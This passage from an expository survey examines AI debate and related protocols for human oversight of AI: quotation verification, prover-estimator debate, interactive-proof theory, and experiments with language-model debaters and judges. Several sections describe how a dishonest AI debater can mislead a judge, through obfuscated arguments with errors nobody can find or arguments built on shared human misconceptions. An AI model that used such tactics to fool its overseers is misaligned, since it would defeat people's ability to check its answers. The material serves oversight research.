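Experts could quote in both debate and consultancy, so comparing the two doesn't show what verification contributes. Khan and colleagues tested that contribution separately, with GPT-4-Turbo as expert and judge. They ran three versions, in which the experts could only argue, only quote, or do both.

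In both debate and consultancy, accuracy was lower when the experts could only argue, because experts on the wrong side could lie more easily. Accuracy was much higher when the experts could only quote than when they could also argue, so adding free text helped the liar more than the honest expert. Of the three formats, quotation alone is closest to the pixel game, since every message is hard evidence. Khan and colleagues still kept the arguments for their main experiments because transcripts with arguments are easier for people to read.

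The arguments-only version of this experiment removed both the quotations and the marks, so it doesn't separate the value of seeing the story's words from the value of knowing that they are genuine. Experimenters could measure the value of knowing by letting debaters quote freely and hiding from the judge which quotations match the story. Neither team ran debates without quotations for human judges.

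A verification mark also helps only if the judge uses it. Khan and colleagues told their judges to trust only verified quotations, but the language-model judges sometimes accepted unverified ones. The receiver in an economist's disclosure game would never make this mistake, because she knows which messages each sender could send.

Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence. Without it, they write, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which his answer is correct, and the judge could not detect it. They expect other subjects to need other kinds of evidence, such as experimental data in physics, and leave open whether the results extend to questions that draw on a large scientific literature.

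### Stronger debaters, consultants and judges

Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 debaters built from four language models to test whether persuasiveness helps the truth or the liar. They made some debaters more persuasive by having them write several versions of an argument or revise it after criticism.

As debaters became more persuasive, they improved more at defending correct answers than wrong ones. When each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions, judges were more accurate with the more persuasive debaters. By contrast, optimising a consultant to persuade helped it more when it argued for a wrong answer, and judges' accuracy fell.

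Michael and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared GPT-4 with more skilled human experts. Accuracy was higher with the humans in debate and lower with them in consultancy, although the difference between GPT-4 and human debaters wasn't statistically significant.

The judge's ability matters too. GPT-4-Turbo judged more accurately than Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo across the whole range of debaters. Longer debates didn't make it more accurate, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate after two rounds. Human judges were no more accurate when they could ask the debaters questions than when they read a finished transcript. They had a fair idea of when they were right. When Khan and colleagues kept only the judgements made with at least 75% confidence, 65% remained, and 94% of those were correct.

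All the models in these experiments date from 2023, and far more capable ones have replaced them. The direction of the trend is therefore more useful than the accuracy figures, but the trend covers a narrow range of skill. Khan and colleagues add that developers had trained these models to be honest, so the results may not hold for models willing to deceive. Michael and colleagues warn that there may be a dishonest strategy their human debaters didn't find.

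### When both sides show only their best lines

Genuine quotations from two opposed sides can still add up to a misleading record. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, model this problem with two advocates who own separate collections of evidence. One wants the receiver's estimate to be high and the other wants it low. They can withhold evidence but can't fake it. Unlike Grossman's apple buyer, the receiver averages what she sees without allowing for how the advocates selected it. Cao and Sun cite experiments in which people correct too little for selection, but note that this doesn't show people make no correction at all.

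Suppose each advocate has 100 studies of the same policy, 20 with an estimated effect of 9 and 80 with an estimated effect of 4, for an average of 5. One advocate shows only studies with the higher estimate and the other shows only studies with the lower one, so the receiver's conclusion depends on how the display works.

- If every study has its own slot, which stays empty when the owner withholds the study, she sees 20 nines and 80 fours. Their average is 5, which is correct.
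- If each advocate gets half of the display and can fill it with any of his studies, nines and fours carry equal weight. She concludes 6.5.

With separate slots, the advocates have no reason to behave differently. Any study above the current average raises it and any study below lowers it, so each advocate shows exactly the studies on his side of 5. Nines are scarce, which limits their influence because an advocate can't move an empty slot's weight to a better study.

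Cao and Sun prove that equal shares with separate slots lead to the correct decision when both advocates draw very many studies from the same population, even a lopsided one. If advocates can move all their unused weight, and the range of possible results is fixed, the decision ends up depending only on the two ends of that range and each advocate's share, and not on the truth.

Debates with quotations resemble the second kind of display. Each debater gets the same number of characters and can use them all on his best lines. If 80 passages favour one answer and 20 the other, and each debater quotes three, the judge sees three passages for each answer. A debate would have to give each page of the story its own small character allowance to copy the separate slots, and a debater would lose that allowance if he quoted nothing from the page.

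The comparison is loose, because both debaters quote from the same text and the judge can, and often should, weigh their arguments instead of averaging. In "The Cool War", for example, the planted invoice counts for more than any number of lines in which Pashkov sounds hostile to the Americans.

Equal slots also have limits within the model. If one advocate's studies vary more widely than the other's, he has more extreme results to show. In one of Cao and Sun's examples, the true effect is either 4 or 6, and its value determines which advocate has the more varied studies. With equal slots, the receiver then estimates 4.3 or 5.7. Her estimate is also less precise because the advocates select which studies she sees. When results are spread evenly over the possible range, the variance of her estimate is 25% higher than if she saw every study.

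### Questioning one model as an interactive proof

A person who questions a single chatbot is like a judge with a consultant. Zhang and colleagues model this person as a verifier who has limited time and sometimes makes mistakes, and ask when her questioning can justify accepting the chatbot's claim. She picks what to check, and each passed check adds evidence. She accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold she fixed in advance, and rejects it if a check fails or she runs out of rounds.

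They prove that this bounds the chance of ever accepting a false claim, provided that someone can supply both how often a false claim can pass a check, whatever the model answers, and how often the person carries out a check wrongly. If a false claim passes each check at most half of the time, it passes five in a row at most about 3% of the time. If the person also wrongly fails 2% of good answers, a true claim gets through five checks about 90% of the time, but through twenty only about 67%. Adding checks therefore makes the person reject more true claims as well as more false ones.

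Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which a second language model played the verifier, on graduate-level science questions and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Answers the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others. The verifier rejected most of the wrong answers the first model had deliberately defended. No people took part, so the simulations don't show how reliably a person would do the checks.

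Quotations don't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem covers only statements that are definitely true or false, but Michael and colleagues' debaters rated the official answer as arguable or wrong 13% of the time. One question asked for the specialities of two doctors in a story and offered "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown". A debater quoted the story to prove that the doctors practised medicine and surgery, so both answers were wrong. The judge chose "Unknown", the official answer.

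More seriously, the software checks only the quotation, not the answer. A consultant with a wrong answer can nearly always find genuine words to quote, so false claims almost always pass. By Zhang and colleagues' standard, a hundred verified quotations are therefore hardly better evidence for the answer than one.

The judge could get a usable bound by picking passages at random herself, but this is slow when few passages expose the wrong answer. If only one of a story's 111 passages does, she has to read 106 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If ten do, she has to read 28 to have the same chance of seeing at least one. She also has to recognise such a passage when she sees it, and a planted invoice may mean little to someone who hasn't read the rest of the story.

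An opponent who has read the story can show the judge the right passage in one turn and explain why it matters. But the theorem doesn't establish how often the opponent will find that passage. In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, the debater with the correct answer had failed to present important evidence when it was needed.

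## AI debates that end in a human judgement

Software can confirm that a story contains a sentence, but a judge still has to decide what the sentence means. Similarly, if a contract requires "reasonable notice" and two AI systems disagree about whether three days is enough, neither can produce evidence that could exist only if its answer were right, and no calculation settles the question. Their debate therefore ends with a claim about what a careful person would conclude.

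To prove results about such debates, theorists take the person's judgement as given and model it as an oracle O that answers yes or no to any short question. They define the correct answer to a long question as the one a reader would reach by asking O every short question that the long one depends on.

### Asking a person about one step

Irving and colleagues' original debate theorem gave both debaters unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) sets more realistic limits. In its protocols, the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem requires, and the verifier does far less. The honest debater still wins against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

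When a debater consults the oracle, it predicts what a person would say, using what it learned in training. When the verifier consults the oracle, it asks a real person, so the number of verifier queries measures how much human work training requires. After training, the system no longer consults people, and users trust Alice's answer as long as Bob doesn't object.

If everyone would answer each question the same way, cross-examination is enough, and a person judges only the one step that Bob disputes. The number of questions does not depend on how many clauses a contract has. Alice can also propose the solution herself, with a written justification, if a person with enough time could check all of it.

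### When people disagree

People often give different answers to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat the oracle's answers as random draws. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and tells Alice to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. For each study, the protocol goes like this:

1. Alice states the probability that a person would call the study clearly flawed, say 3/4.
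2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole part. If the result is at most 3/4, Alice treats the study as flawed and leaves it out. Neither can rig the draw, because the result is evenly spread as long as one of the two numbers is.
3. Bob either accepts the step or stops the debate. If he accepts every step, Alice's final answer stands.
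4. If he stops the debate, the verifier puts the disputed question to many people. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise Bob wins.

The vote tests how well Alice predicts people's opinions. If three quarters of people would judge a sound study to be flawed, she wins by saying 3/4.

The number of people the verifier has to ask depends on how sensitive the final answer is. Let K be a number such that, if the probability of a "yes" changes by at most δ on every question, the probability of the final answer changes by at most Kδ. The verifier then collects

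r = 192d² log 100 answers, where d = ⌈150K⌉

and rules against Alice if her figure is off by at least 1/(4d). When K is 1, she has to be right to within 1/600, and r is about 20 million. The constants suit the proof and are probably far from the best possible (a version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked by computer uses different ones). But even an ordinary opinion poll would need about 350,000 people for a margin of error of 1/600. A "constant" amount of human judgement here means an amount that doesn't grow with the length of the argument, and it can still be enormous.

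K can grow with the length of the argument. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 separate judgements all being "yes", and the chance of each "yes" falls from 100% to 99.9%, the chance of the conclusion falls to 37%. K is then about 1,000. The number of answers the protocol needs grows with K², so it would take more human work than asking about every step. It saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps.

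### Why the judge has to be a black box

A single prover can convince a verifier of any true claim in PSPACE if the verifier can ask random questions, but she needs a formula for whatever she is checking. This is why AI safety researchers use two debaters.

For example, a rule accepts two yes-or-no inputs, x and y, only when x is 1 and y is 0. Only one of the four combinations passes, but a dishonest prover says two do. The verifier writes the rule as the polynomial x(1 − y), which agrees with the rule when x and y are 0 or 1 and can also be evaluated at other numbers.

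1. She asks for the total over both values of y, as a function of x. The true function is x. The prover needs one whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 2, so he sends 2x.
2. She picks x = 7 at random. His function gives 14 there, and the truth is 7.
3. She asks for the function of y when x is 7. The true one is 7(1 − y). He needs values at 0 and 1 that add up to 14, so he sends 14(1 − y).
4. She picks y = 3, where his function gives −28. She works out 7 × (1 − 3) = −14 from her own polynomial and rejects his claim.

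Two different straight lines cross at most once, so she misses the lie only if she happens to pick the point where they cross. In the real protocol, she picks from a huge range of numbers, and the method works for rules with far too many inputs to count.

Step 4 fails if the rule is a person's judgement, because a person can say whether a contract is acceptable with or without a clause, but not whether it is acceptable with the clause present to degree 7. The verifier could calculate a value for such a contract from the person's answers about ordinary contracts, but with 100 optional clauses she would need all 2¹⁰⁰ answers.

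In complexity theory, a result relativises if it holds whatever oracle, or black box, the computations can use. The theorem about single provers and PSPACE doesn't relativise, and neither does the theorem about encoded proofs that a verifier can check in a few places. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that both become false once computations can use an oracle. The debate theorem does relativise, because the judge only has to give a verdict on one line of play at the end of the alternating game, and any oracle can do that. Chen and colleagues cite the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute for the view that a result about interactive proofs has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

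Hard evidence is a black box in the same sense, because the unravelling argument depends only on which types can send which messages. But the receiver in a disclosure game knows which types could have sent each message, whereas a verifier doesn't know the oracle's answer to a question until she asks it.

### One prover and a robust answer

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able AI systems that have a reason to oppose each other, and that at least one of them must be truthful. They would prefer a single prover, but they report a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) that no single-prover protocol can work for every computation with every oracle. If an answer depends on a million unrelated judgements all being right, the verifier has to check nearly all of them.

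Their first solution is to require a robust computation, whose final answer stays the same even if a share ε of the oracle's answers change. The verifier can then spot-check. Against a cheater with limited computing power, the verifier asks a number of questions proportional to 1/ε, however long the computation is. Against a cheater with unlimited power, that number also grows with the number of layers of questions that depend on earlier answers. Chen and colleagues suggest making computations robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

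Some important questions aren't robust. Brown-Cohen and colleagues motivate their work with laws and contracts in which a misplaced comma cost someone millions. Whether such a contract is sound can depend on a single judgement about one comma. Asking more people about each comma reduces mistakes, but a prover who lies about a single comma still changes only a tiny share of the answers.

Chen and colleagues' second condition is that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, like x(1 − y) in the example above. The verifier then needs only one query. Nobody expects a person's judgement to have this form. Chen and colleagues have in mind databases, which can be extended to polynomials in a standard way, but someone trustworthy has to process the whole database to find the polynomial's value at a random point.

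### An error that nobody can find

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out a complete argument that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even if its own reasoning was short. For example, a doctor may recognise a disease at a glance but need a textbook's worth of explanation to justify the diagnosis to a layperson. Theorists therefore want debates in which Alice spells out only the part that Bob disputes, as she did when they counted primes, but this requires Bob to know which part to dispute.

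In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debates between people, mostly on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. This is the obfuscated-arguments problem, which they illustrate with large numbers.

The same thing happens on a small scale if Alice claims that 8051 is prime. A composite number always has a factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 90, so she says that 8051 has no factor from 2 to 45 and none from 46 to 89. Bob can tell she is wrong without knowing a factor. If 8051 were prime, dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by it would leave a remainder of 1, but it leaves 2,274. So he knows one of her two claims about factors is false, but not which.

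With 8051, he can try every possible factor. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. If Bob has to guess which half to challenge in each round, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row, and a debate about RSA-2048 would take about a thousand rounds.

Bob could instead argue that the remainder test is reliable, but he would have to prove it, and Alice could reply that his proof must contain an error that she can't find. The judge would then have two long arguments, and nearly every step she checked in either would be correct. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could see through this trick, because finding a mistake in a proof is much easier than factoring. They couldn't find a similar clue in their physics debates, where the honest arguments, like the dishonest ones, were long and depended on every step.

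Bob is like the seller in Dye's model who knows the quality of his product but has no proof of it. A factor of RSA-2048 exists and would refute Alice, but Bob can't send it because he can't find it. Economists don't need to distinguish between evidence that exists and evidence that can be found, because they list the messages that each type can send and don't ask how long it takes to find them.

### Estimates instead of objections

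Prover-estimator debate, which three of these theorists first proposed in June 2025, no longer requires Bob to find the error. He only has to estimate how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true, and she has to say where his estimates are wrong. In the version from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice might defend a program made of ten functions, all of which have to work. One function is broken, and both debaters know that the program fails, but neither knows which function is at fault.

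1. Alice says that the program works. Bob puts the probability of this at 0.
2. A random draw from Bob's estimate decides whether Alice gets a small initial reward. She gets it if the draw matches her answer, which can't happen here.
3. Alice says that Bob's estimate is too low and breaks her claim into ten subclaims, one for each function.
4. Bob replies that exactly one function is broken and that each is equally likely to be the one. This gives every function a 90% chance of working, but gives the whole program no chance, in line with his first estimate. If the two hadn't matched, Alice could have earned a reward for saying which way he was off.
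5. Alice picks one function, say the seventh, and says whether 90% is too high or too low.
6. A person judges the seventh function. If Alice said "too low", she gains 0.1 if it works and loses 0.9 if it doesn't.

On average, she earns

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

and saying "too high" would also earn her 0. She can profit only if she knows something about the functions that Bob's estimates leave out. To prevent this, Bob needs somewhat more computing power than Alice, including the ability to run her strategy himself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can then find estimates that she can't, on average, tell apart from the truth. If Alice had admitted that the program fails, the draw in step 2 would have matched her answer and earned her the initial reward.

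### Arguments that survive small errors

Now suppose that all ten functions work, but Bob gives the same estimates. Alice picks any function, says that 90% is too low, and gains 0.1 points when a person confirms that the function works. Bob loses only 0.1 points, even though he was completely wrong about the program. With 1,000 functions, he could estimate 99.9% for each and lose only 0.001 points.

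Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the probability of error in each subclaim is at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. The smaller ρ is, the more Bob has to distort his estimates to deny a true conclusion:

| Alice's argument, all of it true | ρ | Bob's highest estimate for each subclaim if he denies the conclusion | Alice's gain when a person confirms one |
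| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 10 subclaims have to hold | 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| All 1,000 subclaims have to hold | 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 66 of 99 papers support her, and she needs 50 | 3.9 | 0.74 | 0.26 |

The last row is Li and colleagues' example of the published papers, where 17 of the 66 have to be false. (The 2025 version of the paper defined stability differently, through conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. Three researchers who are now co-authors found the error and fixed it.)

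The rewards grow by a factor of ρ at each level of subclaims, so an honest Alice who eventually catches Bob in an error recovers whatever she lost earlier. In an argument with d levels, she can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1). A dishonest Alice can't get around this with an unstable argument, because Bob's defence in the broken-program example didn't depend on stability. However, an honest Alice loses if all her arguments are unstable. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, since one false line can ruin them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving them to proof-checking software.

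The theorem also limits how many subclaims Alice can use at once. Bob's computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. For ten subclaims this factor is about a billion, and for 99 papers it has 90 digits. The argument about the papers therefore illustrates stability well, but it has far more subclaims than Bob could handle in this protocol.

In Li and colleagues' later protocol, Bob either samples a subclaim or objects that the argument is too sensitive. He has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but he does not have to estimate what is true. He gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors that could reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and he keeps the sum of all the weights to its minimum, ρ. He then samples a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight.

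For example, a diagnosis may require a positive blood test and at least two of three symptoms, and Alice claims that the test was positive and the patient has all three symptoms. The diagnosis is wrong only if the test was negative or at least two symptoms are missing. Bob gives the test a weight of 1 and each symptom a weight of 1/2, for a sum of 2.5, so he picks the test 40% of the time and each symptom 20% of the time. If the diagnosis is wrong, he has at least a 40% chance of picking a false claim. If he had picked all four claims equally often, he would have missed a false claim about the blood test 75% of the time.

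In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best estimates depend on Alice's strategy, so the theorem covers the case where she chooses her strategy first and he responds to it. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob's sampling rule works against any strategy Alice uses, and an honest Alice wins whatever Bob does. But Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters who argue honestly and reach the correct verdict may still be free to pursue other aims.

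### Training language models on the protocol

These theorems describe good strategies but don't guarantee that training will find them. Debaters might fail to explore some strategies during training, so *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists finding the good ones among the assumptions that debate needs.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on a version of prover-estimator debate, using questions about long texts from the QuALITY collection. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. Stronger language models replaced the human judge and decided each final claim by a majority vote over several checks.

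Training ran for up to 100 rounds, and in each round the two models held three debates per question. After every round, Guan and Hou trained the estimator to reduce the squared difference between its probabilities and the judge's answers. After every fifth round, they used reinforcement learning to reward the prover for exposing bad estimates and reaching correct answers.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed during training. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to train for 120 rounds. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it had the text.

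Guan and Hou say that this doesn't refute the theory, but they describe the failure as structural and not merely a result of scale. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from such small models and shallow debates. A prover that can't break a claim into relevant parts will fail whatever its incentives. They also didn't measure obfuscation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protocol prevents it. The majority votes made the judge's answers steadier, but stability in the theorem is a property of Alice's argument, which voting doesn't change.

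### Judges who make mistakes

Economists have studied what a receiver can achieve with tests that sometimes give the wrong result. In Ball and Kattwinkel's *Probabilistic Verification in Mechanism Design* (2019), the receiver hears a claim and then chooses a test, which each type of sender passes with some probability. When the receiver is a seller testing buyers, his maximum profit rises smoothly as the tests improve, from what he could earn with no tests to what he could earn if he knew each buyer's type.

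A bad test can reveal the whole truth if the receiver can impose fines. Suppose true claims pass 90% of the time and false ones 30%, and a sender gets $1 for passing and pays $1 for failing. Someone with a true claim expects 0.9 − 0.1 = $0.80, and someone with a false claim expects 0.3 − 0.7 = −$0.40. Only senders with true claims will make a claim, so the receiver can believe every claim, including the 10% that fail.

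Random mistakes by judges are also manageable, but they increase the number of debates needed. In Li and colleagues' protocol with ρ = 4 and three levels, a lying Alice loses each debate with probability at least 1/64. If judges never err, an honest Alice never loses, so a single loss exposes a liar, and 293 debates are enough to catch one with 99% probability. If judges err at random 1% of the time, an honest Alice has only about a 5% chance of winning all 293, so the verifier has to count losses rather than reject her after one. An honest Alice loses about 1% of her debates and a lying one at least 2.5%, and telling them apart reliably takes roughly 1,500 debates.

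None of this helps if people tend to make the same mistake. When each person independently has a 60% chance of getting a question right, a majority of 101 people is right about 98% of the time. But if 60% of people share a misconception, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time, and asking more people makes a wrong majority more likely. Fines don't help either, because if false claims pass 60% of the time and true ones 40%, any scheme that rewards passing favours the liar. The receiver could reward failing instead only if she already knew which questions people get wrong.

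In the debate theorems, the oracle's answers define what is correct, so a shared misconception doesn't count as an error. An honest Alice has to defend the misconception, and Bob loses if he challenges it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether their 2023 results extend to an oracle that is wrong on some questions. The 2026 paper on prover-estimator debate still lists systematic human error as a problem for future work.

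Robust and stable arguments give some protection because they can survive a few wrong answers, whatever the cause. The number they can survive depends on where the wrong answers fall. For example, in an argument with three levels, each true claim might rest on 99 subclaims, of which 66 are true and at least 50 must be judged true. If people misjudge 0.5% of the 970,299 claims at the bottom, and the errors are scattered at random, the conclusion is almost certainly safe. But 4,913 (17³) wrong judgements, also 0.5%, are enough to reverse it if they fall in the right places.

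Alice also chooses how to break up her argument. If she can predict which questions people get wrong, she can look for an argument that depends on those wrong answers. Even if Bob knows what she is doing, the person he sends the disputed claim to will agree with her. A receiver who knew how often people misjudge such claims could discount their verdicts, as the landlord can discount a bank's signature. To estimate that rate, the receiver would need similar questions whose answers she can check without relying on human judgement.
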